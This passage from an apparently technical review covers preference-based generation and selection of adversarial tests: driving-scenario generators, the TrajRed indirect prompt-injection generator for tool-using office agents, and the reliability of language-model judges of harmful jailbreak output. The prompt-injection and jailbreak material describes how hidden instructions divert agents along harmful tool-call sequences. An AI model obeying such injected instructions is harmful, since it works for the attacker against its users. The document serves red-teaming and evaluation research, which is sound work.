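| Generator trained on refreshed pairs (ADV-0) | 74.3% | 25.5% | 48.58 | 0.520 |

Fixed pairs led to more crashes than resampling from an untrained generator, and even more than using no adversarial scenarios. On crashes, reward and safety cost, both methods that used current labels beat all three that didn't. Fixed pairs probably did badly because they came from the policy before training, so the generator learned to exploit the weaknesses of a policy that could barely drive. This is the least favorable version of fixed labels, and pairs built halfway through training might have done better.

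The drop in crashes is also unusually large with TD3, the learning algorithm used in this comparison. Refreshed pairs cut its crash rate by 5.9 percentage points compared with resampling alone, while the average cut for the other five algorithms in the study was about 1 point. The gain in reward was less unusual, and one of the other algorithms, PPO-Lag, gained nearly twice as much. These figures measure how well the scenarios train a driver, which is only indirect evidence of how good they would be as tests.

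Testing a finished system is easier, because labels based on the current version stay valid until the developers change it. The labels then need replacing, as the repeated Rainbow Teaming search suggests, since it found new successful prompts against a retrained model.

The researchers also prove a lower bound on how well the policy will do in real traffic:

$$J_{\mathrm{real}} \ge J_{\mathrm{adv}} - \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, G_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

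$J$ is the expected return, $V_{\max}$ the largest possible return and $\gamma$ the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards. The proof assumes that the reference model matches real traffic, and even then the bound guarantees very little. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a divergence of just 0.01, the amount subtracted is 14 times the largest possible return. The bound explains why the generator should stay close to normal traffic, but it can't be used to certify that a policy is safe.

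### AlignADV: solvable paths win

ADV-0's labels favour scenarios with unavoidable crashes because these give the driving policy a very low return. By contrast, AlignADV, the system in *From Attacks to Curricula*, uses its preference pairs to train the generator to produce scenarios in which the driving policy can avoid a crash.

An expert program drives the car against each of 32 candidate paths. It is given the positions of all other vehicles over the next few moments. It brakes to avoid a collision in front or to the side, and accelerates to avoid one from behind if the road ahead is clear. A path counts as solvable if the program avoids a collision and completes at least 85 per cent of its route.

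AlignADV then pairs a random solvable path with a random unsolvable one from the same scene. It skips scenes in which every path is solvable. If no path is solvable, it prefers the one that lets the expert get further along the route, provided the difference is more than 2 percentage points.

| | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsolvable paths | 606 | 20 |
| Solvable share | 96.05% | 99.87% |
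| Average minimum time to collision | 0.582 s | 0.577 s |
| Average distance between paths | 2.77 m | 2.71 m |

The new paths were about as threatening as the old ones, as measured by time to collision (how long two vehicles would take to hit each other at their current speeds), and nearly as varied. The preference pairs don't reward danger, so the generator apparently kept producing threatening paths because it stayed close to the model it started from.

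The share of unsolvable paths was small even before training, but there were 606 of them across 480 scenes, more than one per scene on average. AlignADV then chooses the path most likely to make the current policy crash, so it is likely to pick one where the collision is unavoidable. A filter using the same expert could have removed all 606, but training the generator avoids having to run the expert on every new path while the driving policy learns.

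The figures probably overstate the generator's improvement. The expert that labelled the pairs also measured the improvement. The counts also match 32 paths for each of the 480 scenes in the study, which would include scenes that supplied training pairs. The expert is also an imperfect measure of solvability. It can see the future, so it may avoid a collision that no real driver could, but it steers only to follow its lane, so it will fail some scenarios that a driver could escape by swerving.

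Driving policies trained on the more solvable scenarios crashed in 33.3 per cent of adversarial scenes, compared with 35.8 per cent for policies trained with CAT. In normal traffic the rates were 14.8 and 16.0 per cent, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. When AlignADV also predicted which scenarios the current policy would fail and trained on those more often, the crash rate in normal traffic fell from 14.8 to 11.8 per cent, a larger reduction than retraining the generator had produced.

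### Pairs for agents

In *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, Zhu and Yang (2026) apply the same method to AI agents that do office work with software tools. They test for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads during its task, such as an email. Their generator, TrajRed, adapts a fixed set of attack templates to each task.

Zhu and Yang measure an attack's progress along a known harmful sequence of tool calls. If the sequence has four calls and the agent makes the first three in order, the score is 0.75, even if it makes other calls in between. With labels based only on final success, all failed attacks would count as equal, even if one got the agent most of the way to the attacker's goal.

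For each task and template, the untrained generator writes ten candidates, and the agent runs with each one. TrajRed compares candidates only if they share a user task, attacker's goal and template, because an easy task could otherwise make a weak attack look strong. It keeps a pair if the scores differ by at least 0.1. This gave 16,143 pairs. It then multiplies the DPO loss for each pair by the difference in scores, so a pair with scores of 0.75 and 0 counts three times as much as a pair with scores of 0.5 and 0.25.

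The main experiment tested an agent based on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on tasks that had not been used for training. Zhu and Yang trained several versions of the generator to separate the effects of the design:

| How the generator trained | Attack success rate | Average progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Imitating successful attacks | 26.7% | 34.4% |
| Pairs labelled by final success | 37.0% | 41.0% |
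| Pairs labelled by progress, equal weights | Below 37.0% | 42.6% |
| Pairs labelled by progress, weighted by the difference | 41.8% | 46.6% |

Imitation didn't help, perhaps because it trains the generator only on attacks that worked, while preference pairs also include examples of what to avoid. Unweighted progress labels moved agents further along the harmful sequence but produced fewer completed attacks than labels based on final success. With weights, progress labels produced more completed attacks than final-success labels did.

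The best rival generator had a success rate of 34.9 per cent. These rates are averages that give equal weight to four types of workplace, although the number of test cases in each ranges from 14 to 82. TrajRed's largest lead was on a workplace messaging system with only 16 cases, where it succeeded 77.1 per cent of the time against 58.3. Weighting every case equally gives overall rates of about 29 per cent for TrajRed and 25 per cent for the rival.

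Progress along one sequence is also an imperfect measure of danger, because an agent can reach the same harmful result by another route. One rival generator had a success rate of 19.0 per cent on travel tasks but average progress of only 11.9 per cent, so some of its attacks must have succeeded without completing the listed sequence. Training a generator on progress does not reward it for finding those other routes.

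When Zhu and Yang switched the target to an agent based on Gemma-3-12B, a model from another family, TrajRed's success rate fell to 29.3 per cent, but average progress was almost unchanged at 45.2 per cent. The attacks still diverted the new agent, but it completed the harmful task less often.

### What a computed label adds

In all four systems, a program computes the labels from scores or simulations, so the pairs add no information and discard some. For example, candidates with scores of 9, 8 and 1 produce the same three pairs as candidates with scores of 9, 2 and 1, although the middle candidate is close to the best in the first group and close to the worst in the second.

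Preference pairs make the generator convenient to train. A program that already has scores could use them as rewards for reinforcement learning, but the ADV-0 paper argues that this is unstable for driving paths because the updates vary so much, and that the generator tends to settle on a few attacks. DPO replaces reinforcement learning with a loss that works like logistic regression. The evidence that DPO is more stable is thin. The only rival in the paper's comparison that updated its generator by reinforcement learning did worse than ADV-0, but it also differed in how it used real traffic.

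Pairs can also express a strict priority, such as SAGE's map rule, which a weighted score can match only with a very large penalty.

Without the magnitudes, DPO's loss also sets no limit on how strongly the generator comes to prefer the better path. DPO's derivation assumes that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which a path with a value 1 point higher wins 73 per cent of the time. The loss is then lowest when the generator's preference for the better path matches that probability. But a computed label favours the same path every time, so the loss keeps falling as the generator's preference grows. How far the generator moves then depends largely on when training stops. ADV-0's proof treats minimising this loss as equivalent to finding the exp(value/temperature) optimum, but the two aren't equivalent when labels never vary.

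A low temperature leaves even more room to drift. In the earlier example, the formula gave 0.8 once the preferred path had gained a factor of four over the rejected one. AlignADV and TrajRed both set the temperature in the loss to 0.05, which raises the factor needed to reach 0.8 to about a trillion.

TrajRed's weights make large differences count for more, which restores some of the lost magnitudes and may explain why the weights helped. But they still don't give the generator a point at which to stop. In the derivation, the difference between the two terms inside $\sigma$ equals the difference in value at the optimum, so a more direct remedy would be to train the generator to match the difference in value instead of a label.

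Discarding magnitudes does less harm when they are unreliable. In ADV-0, replacing the quick estimates with returns from full simulations barely changed the policies' average crash rate, from 24.0 to 23.7 per cent. Adding 10 per cent noise to the estimates raised it only to 24.3 per cent. Changing what the score included had a larger effect than changing its precision. When the score measured collisions alone, the crash rate rose to 27.0 per cent.

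A label computed from a score can't correct for anything the score leaves out. ADV-0's score doesn't distinguish crashes a competent driver would have avoided from those nobody could, and AlignADV's pairs don't distinguish dangerous solvable paths from harmless ones. A ranking modeled on SAGE's could combine the two approaches. Any solvable path would be preferred to any unsolvable one, and between two solvable paths, the one with the lower return would be preferred. This would require a full simulation with the expert for each of the 32 candidates, the kind of computation that ADV-0's estimates were designed to avoid.

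## How reliable the comparisons are

A formula labels a given pair the same way every time, but a person or a language model may not. For the comparisons to be reliable, each judge should be consistent, different judges should agree, and the candidate they prefer should expose the worse failure. Judges that always picked the longer response would be consistent and agree with each other, but they would be measuring length instead of harm.

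Most research on language models as judges uses ordinary text, such as news summaries and chat answers. It shows how these judges tend to go wrong, although their error rates may differ on adversarial tests.

### Repeating a choice

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare the same two answers 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6 per cent of the verdicts differed from the majority verdict on that question. The rate was 2.9 per cent on 14 of the questions and 23.6 per cent on the other 15. The order of the answers varied at random, so some of these differences came from position rather than chance. Turning off random sampling cut the rate to 2.8 per cent for one model and 7.9 per cent for the other.

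A majority vote needed 11 votes to match the 50-vote verdict 95 per cent of the time. The 50-vote verdict shows only which option the judge picks most often over many votes, and that choice may be wrong. The verdict also depends on how the instructions are worded. When Yagubyan reworded them without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases.

Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, measured the effect of position by showing four judges each pair of summaries in both orders. When the judges had to name a winner, they chose the same position both times, and therefore different summaries, on 24 to 53 per cent of pairs. A judge guessing at random would do this on 50 per cent of pairs.

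The favoured position depended on the prompt's layout. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, it was the position next to the news article. Engineers therefore can't assume that a judge is always biased towards the first response. They have to test both orders with the prompt they will use.

Length had a large effect too. The longer summary won 74 per cent of the decided pairs before the researchers matched the lengths, and 57 per cent afterwards. Matching lengths is harder with harmful responses, because a longer one may contain more harm.

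When the only change was to let the judges answer "equal", disagreement between the two orders rose in six of eight settings, often because a judge named a winner in one order and answered "equal" in the other. Zarei and colleagues also had the judges assess four criteria separately, with or without writing an analysis of each summary first. The analysis and the "equal" option together cut disagreement by 44 to 65 per cent, compared with using neither. But the judges became much less decisive. They answered "equal" in both orders on 51 to 67 per cent of comparisons, and named the same winner in both orders on only 9 to 29 per cent. In a search that keeps the stored test unless a new one wins, that many ties would protect good tests but slow improvement.

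Even with both remedies, swapping the order of two summaries changed the judges' verdicts on which was more informative in a median of 43 per cent of cases, compared with 4 per cent for fluency. Like informativeness, a response's usefulness to a criminal depends on its content, so it is probably one of the harder qualities to compare.

### Circular preferences

A judge can give the same answer every time it compares a given pair and still have circular preferences among three candidate tests. If each new test is compared only with the stored winner, whichever of the three arrives last will win, because the winner of the first comparison always loses to the remaining test.

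In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) found cycles, where a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, in 4 to 8 per cent of cases with GPT-4-Turbo and 21 to 23 per cent with the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-4-Turbo produced the most cycles when all three candidates were close in quality. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which tests judges on long answers to questions, reports cycle rates of 4.7 per cent for GPT-4o, 12.2 per cent for Llama-4 and 15.3 per cent for Gemini-2.5.

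Random choices would produce cycles 25 per cent of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was not far from guessing. A judge that is right on each pair with probability 0.8, with independent errors, would produce them 16 per cent of the time (0.8² × 0.2 + 0.2² × 0.8). A much lower rate means either that errors are rare or that they follow a pattern, as with a judge that always picks the longer response and so never produces a cycle.

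Rare cycles can still affect many decisions. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 articles. When the judges compared coherence, only 0.8 to 4.1 per cent of triples were circular, but 33 to 50 per cent of the articles had at least one cycle. This is partly because eight summaries form 56 triples, so cycles spread randomly at a rate of 1 per cent would affect 43 per cent of articles. Some articles had far more cycles, with up to 30 per cent of their triples circular. Repairing the rankings with an algorithm did not consistently improve agreement with people, so Gupta and Kumar suggest using cycles to select cases for human review.

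Xu and colleagues compared every language model with every other and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the results. This raised the correlation with a ranking based on human votes from 95.0 to 96.4 per cent. But they compared the models over many prompts, so errors on single prompts could cancel out, whereas a search that keeps one test per cell does no such averaging.

Checking both orders also removes most cycles. When Zarei and colleagues looked only at triples in which a judge picked the same winner in both orders for all three pairs, at most 1.7 per cent were circular. But only 15 to 46 per cent of the triples met that condition.

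### Agreement with other judges and with people

Language models became more widely used as judges after Lianmin Zheng and colleagues tested them in 2023. Yagubyan recounts that GPT-4's judgements in that study matched human preferences well overall, but that the position and length of the answers influenced them. *MindTailor* (2026) reports that people in the same study agreed with each other about 81 per cent of the time when ties were left out and 63 per cent when ties counted. In *MindTailor*'s own comparisons of emotional support, any two of three judges agreed on 66 to 76 per cent of pairs, or 82 to 91 per cent when neither judge had called a tie. Agreement rates are therefore hard to compare unless ties are handled the same way.

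They also depend on how often two judges would agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}}$$

Chance-corrected agreement is 0 when judges agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. The human labellers in the Rainbow Teaming study would score about 0.6, since they agreed 83 per cent of the time and chance would give 58 per cent. Yagubyan's two judges scored 0.51. In Zarei and colleagues' study, where judges could call ties, pairs of judges scored from 0.29 to 0.52.

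Agreement is lower when the candidates are close. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) reports three human votes on each of 400 comparisons between caregiving agents. The language model's choice matched the human majority 81 per cent of the time. Kappa was 0.78 for a comparison in which one agent was clearly better and 0.43 for a close one, where people's written reasons showed different priorities. People comparing driving clips could differ in the same way. One might pick the run that came closer to a crash, and another the run in which the car made the worse decision. Stating the purpose of the comparison more clearly might settle such a disagreement, but collecting more votes won't.

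A judge can appear much more accurate in validation than it will be in use. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) compared GPT-5's scores for chat answers with reference scores supplied with the data. The correlation was 0.47 across all answers but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt, because much of the overall agreement was about which prompts tended to get good answers. Adding deliberately bad answers raised the overall correlation to 0.82 with the same judge. A search soon has to choose between good candidates, so engineers need to validate its judge on pairs of similar quality.

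### Comparing and scoring

Landesberg also had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of answers, both by scoring each answer separately and by comparing the two. Comparison captured 61 per cent of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought over random ones, while scoring captured 21 per cent. Scores often tied, and when they tied but the reference scores favoured one answer, comparison picked that answer 78.5 per cent of the time. Comparison's accuracy was 66 per cent when the difference in quality was small and 94 per cent when it was large. Some of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which made both methods look better. In a stricter test with four candidates, where the judge compared every pair and the cost of each method counted, comparison did worse than scoring.

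*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion. The researchers had four open-weight judges choose between two answers, then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, with instructions not to change its content. The judges' preference flipped in about 35 per cent of comparisons, but in only 9 per cent of cases when they scored the answers separately.

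These answers had no objective measure of quality, so some of the rewrites may have been real improvements. A second experiment avoided this problem by using formatting instructions that a program could check. When an answer that broke one or two instructions was made more assertive, comparisons picked the correct answer much less often, while scoring stayed about as accurate.

The two results fit together once the ties are set side by side:

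| Pairs of answers | Scores that tie | Comparisons that tie |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mostly different in quality (Landesberg) | 60% | 4% |
| Equal in quality by design (Tripathi and colleagues) | 85–93% | 2–7% |

Comparisons almost never tie, even when neither answer is better. A forced choice can bring out a real difference that the scores don't show, but when there is none, the judge has to choose on some other basis, such as tone. The judges also differed, with GPT-5 being much stronger than the open models, which had between 3 billion and 72 billion parameters.

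If a judge consistently favours assertive responses when choosing between equally good tests, the whole collection will drift towards them over thousands of rounds, even though any one of those choices does no harm.

Neither pairwise comparison nor scoring is always more reliable. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) found no significant difference between the two. Many of the models it tested gave every response the same score, which made their scores useless, but one model whose scores varied agreed with people better when scoring than when comparing. A system can combine the methods by comparing only candidates with equal scores, as T-MAP does. Irrelevant features influence the judge most on these pairs, so it should be able to declare a tie.

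When a language model ranks several candidates at once, the order of any two can also depend on which others are in the group. When Tripathi and colleagues swapped the third answer in a group for a different one, the order of the other two reversed in 7 to 17 per cent of cases.

### Rule-based scores and human preference in driving

A formula that scores driving is perfectly repeatable, but it can be wrong in the same way every time. The Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS), a widely used measure of driving quality, multiplies penalties for serious violations, such as collisions, by a weighted average of qualities such as progress and lane keeping. A car fails on lane keeping if it stays more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for over two seconds, so a driver who sensibly moves over to pass a stopped van can fail.

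In *DriveCritic*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for recorded scenes in which trained human drivers scored poorly on lane keeping or progress. They paired each human path with an alternative that made a different trade-off, and one of the researchers picked the better path in 1,166 test pairs. EPDMS, a driving score, agreed with those choices 41 per cent of the time. Because the researchers had searched for scenes where the score was likely to go wrong, this figure doesn't measure its accuracy in general.

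A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, trained to make the same choice agreed with the annotator on 76 per cent of pairs. However, the annotator preferred the human path in 912 of the 1,166 pairs, so always choosing the human path would have scored 78 per cent. The model's input didn't identify the human path, but the model may have learned to recognise human driving, because more than half of its training labels were assigned by assuming that the human path was better. It also changed its answer on 18 per cent of pairs when the two paths swapped places. There was only one annotator, so it is unknown how often another expert would have agreed.

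Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *DriveJudge*, keep the rules but use a vision-language model to decide which of them apply to a scene:

$$S = \frac{\sum_m g_m w_m s_m}{\sum_m g_m w_m}$$

Here $s_m$ is the score on rule $m$, $w_m$ is its weight, and $g_m$ is 1 if the rule applies and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a car passes roadworks with full marks for safety and progress but zero for lane keeping, and the three rules have equal weights. The ordinary average is 0.67. If the model decides that lane keeping doesn't apply, the overall score is 1. A program still measures the distances, which vision-language models judge poorly.

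People labelled 33,577 two-second clips as reasonable or unreasonable driving. On the test clips, DriveJudge scored a randomly chosen reasonable clip above a randomly chosen unreasonable one 79 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for EPDMS. The researchers had picked scenes in which human drivers scored poorly on the rules, which puts EPDMS at a disadvantage.

Sun and colleagues then tested DriveJudge on 862 of the DriveCritic pairs, after removing 304 as ambiguous. DriveJudge matched the annotator's choice on 82.8 per cent, compared with 76.3 per cent for DriveCritic and 56.5 per cent for EPDMS. A measure that always favours the human path scored 70.5 per cent on the remaining pairs (608 of 862). If the labels stayed the same, the annotator must have preferred the human path in all 304 removed pairs. The original set contained exactly 304 pairs in which the paths differed only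 in progress and the annotator preferred the slower, human one. The cleaning may therefore have removed all of these pairs, which would explain nearly all of the rise in EPDMS's accuracy from 41 to 56.5 per cent.

Both studies evaluate recorded or proposed paths in traffic that doesn't react to them, and neither compares two adversarial tests to see which exposes the worse failure. But they show how a rule can create false positives. If a test counts any long departure from the lane as a failure, a generator can succeed by parking a van in the road so that the car has to drive around it.

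### Harm judges under attack

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checks judges of harmful text against human labels on the kind of material that automated attacks produce. The researchers tried 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, on four open models using five attack methods. One made the request directly. Others added optimised strings of characters, had a second model refine the prompt, or tried up to 10,000 random variations (best-of-N).

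An automatic judge, StrongREJECT, scored the responses, and people labelled only those it flagged as harmful. They rated these from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or higher counted as harmful. Instructions that wouldn't work could still count as harmful, because the labels measured whether the model had complied.

The researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves and paid others to label 4,272, for a total of 6,642, although the paper gives 6,442 in one place. They reviewed 90 of the paid assignments and agreed with 95 per cent of the labels. Only 1,437 responses, or 22 per cent, were harmful. The paper gives this share as 78 per cent, but its counts, and its remark that there were fewer responses at each higher level of harm, show that it swapped the percentages for harmful and harmless responses. Nearly four in five flagged responses were therefore false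 positives, even under a broad definition of harm.

The researchers next tested four other judges on 2,746 of these responses, half of them harmful. The judges' average accuracy was 53 or 57 per cent (the paper gives both), when guessing would give 50. Three things affected it:

- **The attack.** Some attacks produce garbled text unlike anything the judges had learned from.
- **The model under attack.** HarmBench's own judge was right on 45 per cent of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to direct requests and 58 per cent of those from a larger Gemma model.
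- **The kind of request.** Accuracy varied widely from one request to another.

These figures come from responses that StrongREJECT had already flagged, which removed most plain refusals and left many harmless responses that look harmful. Judges would probably be much more accurate on unfiltered output, where refusals are common. The study measures how well a second judge can identify the first judge's false positives, which is close to what an engineer needs to know about a selected test set. It doesn't measure how many harmful responses StrongREJECT missed.

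The four judges rated one response at a time, but the area under the ROC curve shows how well their scores rank pairs. It is the probability that a judge scores a random harmful response above a random harmless one. For one judge, JailJudge, this probability was only 0.48 to 0.64 on responses from Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the attack.

Direct comparison might do better, as it did with GPT-5, but the study didn't test it. Some errors should cancel in a comparison. If a judge overrates everything a particular model writes, both responses from that model benefit equally. Errors caused by a difference in style between two attacks don't cancel. A judge forced to choose also picks a winner even when both responses are harmless.

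The false positives change which attacks look strong. The researchers corrected each attack success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are harmful. For example, if an attack has a reported rate of 80 per cent and the judge's precision on that attack is 25 per cent, the corrected rate is 20 per cent. In one comparison, best-of-N had the highest reported success rate and the lowest corrected one. According to the human ratings, longer attacks didn't reliably produce more harmful responses.

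One remedy in *A Coin Flip for Safety* is to collect several flagged responses to each request. If each has a 22 per cent chance of being harmful, independently of the others, the probability that at least one is harmful is 0.71 for five responses and 0.92 for ten. This gives better evidence that the model can fail, but someone still has to find out which responses are harmful.

Using more judges helped less than expected because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. On some requests they were almost unanimous and consistently wrong. When three of the four judges were wrong about a response, the fourth judge's accuracy could fall as low as 17 per cent. If their errors had been independent, the fourth judge's accuracy would not have depended on whether the others were wrong. The researchers collected 971 responses that at most one judge assessed correctly, as a stress test for future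 judges.

Keeping only the 41 requests that the judges handled best raised average accuracy to 70 per cent, which makes comparisons between attacks more trustworthy. The drawback for choosing safety tests is that this drops the kinds of harm that automatic judges are worst at recognising.

### How selection magnifies errors

A judge with a low error rate can still select mostly bad tests if good candidates are rare. Let $\pi$ be the share of candidates that are effective, $d$ the share of these that the judge detects, and $f$ its false-alarm rate on the rest. The share of kept candidates that are effective is

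$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

If 5 per cent of 1,000 candidates are effective, a judge that detects 90 per cent of the effective ones and wrongly accepts 10 per cent of the rest keeps 45 effective candidates and 95 ineffective ones, so only 32 per cent of the kept tests are effective.

| Effective candidates before selection | After selection, 10% false alarms | After selection, 2% false alarms |
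| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 90% | 98% |
| 5% | 32% | 70% |
| 1% | 8% | 31% |

The top row shows how a judge performs when researchers validate it on a balanced set, while the lower rows are closer to how it performs in a search.

An attack that makes more attempts can look stronger just because the judge has more chances to be wrong. If a judge wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless responses, 100 independent harmless attempts produce at least one false success 87 per cent of the time ($1 - 0.98^{100}$). With 10,000 attempts, the limit for best-of-N in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a false-alarm rate of one in 5,000 gives about the same probability.

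Keeping only the winner of each comparison creates the opposite risk, which is losing a good test. Suppose the best candidate is already stored and ten weaker ones challenge it in turn. If the judge is right 80 per cent of the time, the best candidate survives all ten comparisons with probability $0.8^{10}$, or 11 per cent. Extra votes help if their errors are independent:

| How the judge decides | A weaker challenger wins | The best candidate survives ten |
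| --- | --- | --- |
| One vote | 20% | 11% |
| Majority of three votes | 10% | 33% |
| Four votes, and a tie keeps the stored test | 3% | 76% |
| Any number of votes, if they all share the same errors | 20% | 11% |

Taking the majority of three independent votes raises a judge's accuracy from 80 to about 90 per cent ($0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$). If half of the errors instead come from a fixed bias, so that the judge is always wrong on the same 10 per cent of pairs, three votes raise accuracy to 87 per cent, and more votes cannot raise it above 90 per cent.

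### Reducing the errors

The easiest way to guard against losing a good test is to store every candidate that gets replaced. After the search, the judge can compare the former winners with one another in both orders. Eleven candidates make only 55 pairs, and the best one gets ten comparisons instead of being discarded after a single mistake by the judge.

A second judge can remove many false positives if its mistakes differ from the first judge's. In the example with 140 kept tests, an independent judge with the same error rates would keep about 40 of the 45 effective tests and 10 of the 95 others, which raises the effective share from 32 to 81 per cent. A judge that shares all of the first one's errors would remove nothing. It is sensible to use judges from different companies, but the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* had different developers and still shared failures, so engineers have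 to measure how much the judges' errors overlap. *Who can we trust?* (2026) pools several judges and estimates how reliable each one's comparisons are. If such an estimate is based only on agreement, a bias that most of the judges share will make them appear reliable.

People can measure precision, the share of kept tests that are effective, by labelling a random sample of them. If they find 32 effective tests in a sample of 100, the true share in a large set is probably between about 23 and 41 per cent. To check the comparisons, people should also choose between the two tests in pairs from late in the search, where the tests are most closely matched, without seeing the judge's verdict.

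Missed tests are much harder to count. In the same example, the judge discards 860 candidates, and only 5 of them are effective, so a random sample of 100 discards has about a 46 per cent chance of including any of those 5.

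## How this differs from preference learning in model training

Most preference pairs in AI research are used to change how a model behaves after release. Test selection uses judges and formulas from that work, but the same rules of thumb may not apply.

### Training a model on preferences

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained game-playing agents and simulated robots to pursue goals that nobody had written down as a formula. A person watched two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, called them equal or declined to compare them. A neural network learned from these judgements to assign a reward to each moment, using the Bradley–Terry formula with a clip's total reward as its score. Reinforcement learning then trained the agent to earn more predicted reward, and the person compared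 new clips of the updated agent. With 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright.

Preference training for language models follows the same outline. A judge compares two answers to one prompt, and training makes answers like the preferred one more likely, either through a fitted reward model or directly, as in DPO. Some developers now use other rewards, such as the rubrics in *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), where a language model checks an answer against a weighted list of criteria. Researchers also still train agents on comparisons of clips, and *SP3O* (2026) does so without first fitting a reward model.

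In each case, the preference describes how the finished model should behave, and training changes the model to match.

### Crediting a test or an answer

In ordinary training, the label shows which of two answers to the same prompt is preferred, whereas in test selection it shows which of two different prompts is preferred. The judge's task can still look identical, since Rainbow Teaming's judge compares two responses and ignores the prompts that produced them.

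A verdict is a less reliable label for the prompts than for the responses the judge compared. Suppose prompt A draws an unsafe response 60 per cent of the time and prompt B does so 30 per cent of the time, and the judge never misreads a response. With one response to each prompt, only A's is unsafe in 42 per cent of comparisons, only B's is unsafe in 12 per cent, and both are safe or both are unsafe in the other 46 per cent. If the judge picks at random in those cases, B wins 35 per cent of all comparisons. Those verdicts rank the prompts wrongly even though they are not wrong about the responses.

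Test selection also usually reverses the preference used in model training, because it favors the more revealing failure. However, the preference depends on the purpose of the comparison. The experts who compared air-taxi landings and the annotators who watched traffic videos chose the more realistic option, much as someone training a good pilot or driver might.

Developers can reuse test pairs for training by reversing the labels, so that the less harmful response becomes the preferred one, but only if that response was a good answer. If both responses explain how to build a bomb and one leaves out a few details, the reversed pair trains the model to prefer vaguer bomb instructions. Samvelyan and colleagues avoided this problem by training their model to refuse the winning prompts.

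### What remains after the comparison

Filtering produces a set of examples, while training produces a changed model, and the developers could delete the preference pairs afterwards. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) analyses when to apply a preference. Training builds it into the model, while a threshold or a choice among several outputs applies it later. His analysis favours applying it later if objectives may change. Building it in can be better if the objective is stable, or if applying it later would demand too much of the people responsible. For example, if realism becomes more important, an engineer with stored candidates can rank them again, but one who has only a trained generator has to retrain it.

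SAGE and the other trained generators fall between test selection and preference learning, because training changes the generator but not the system under test. The distinction is even less clear when selected failures become training data. In the Stable Diffusion study, the researchers used one to four human judgements to choose which failures to repair, so a preference about tests determined what the model learned. After such a repair, the old tests can still show whether the repair holds, but they are poor evidence about failures in general.

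### How labels go out of date

Preference labels become outdated in both uses. Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all their comparisons at the start of training. In the video game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so it kept up the same volley endlessly. The early labels were still correct, but they covered too few of the situations that the agent reached later. Wen, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *MAGIC* that fixed preference data in safety training similarly fall behind new attacks.

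A test label can become false when the model under test changes. If prompt A beat prompt B because it drew detailed instructions for a crime, that label is wrong for a later version of the model that refuses A but not B. This is why ADV-0 refreshes its pairs as the driver learns. Other labels on the same candidates, such as whether a car's path is physically possible, can last much longer because they don't depend on the software the car under test is running.

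### How much of the ranking must be right

A search that keeps one test per cell only needs the judge to identify the best candidate, so mistakes in ranking the rest do no harm. Zhang and colleagues show that training depends less on an accurate ranking over the whole range than it seems to, even though the model learns from both good and bad answers.

They start from the same optimum as DPO and measure an answer's quality by its rank among the original model's answers, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. With a perfect judge, the trained model produces answers of quality $u$ with density

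$$\frac{e^{u/\tau}}{\tau\,(e^{1/\tau}-1)}$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature. As the temperature falls, more of the output comes from what used to be the top tenth, much as it does when a filter picks the best of a larger group:

| Training temperature | Output from the original top tenth | Selection without training | Winners from the top tenth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 15% | Best of 2 | 19% |
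| 0.2 | 40% | Best of 5 | 41% |
| 0.1 | 63% | Best of 10 | 65% |
| 0.05 | 86% | Best of 20 | 88% |

Zhang and colleagues calculate that training with a judge who correctly orders only the top 10 per cent of answers gets close to the best achievable result once the model has moved a moderate distance from its starting point. This assumes that the judge's mistakes about the other answers don't promote any of them into the top group. Their experiments are consistent with this. They refined a rubric for medical questions by having a language model find the differences between pairs of answers. Training with a rubric refined on one pair of good answers gave a win rate of 22.4 per cent against a stronger model. Using one pair of excellent answers raised this to 26.5 per cent, and using four varied pairs of excellent answers raised it to 34.4 per cent.

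A judge that selects well can still be a poor choice for training. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 reward models on picking the one correct answer out of four. The scores strongly predicted how well a reward model would choose among finished answers, but were less predictive of how well it would work in training. Training performance could drop significantly if the reward model and the model being trained came from different lineages.

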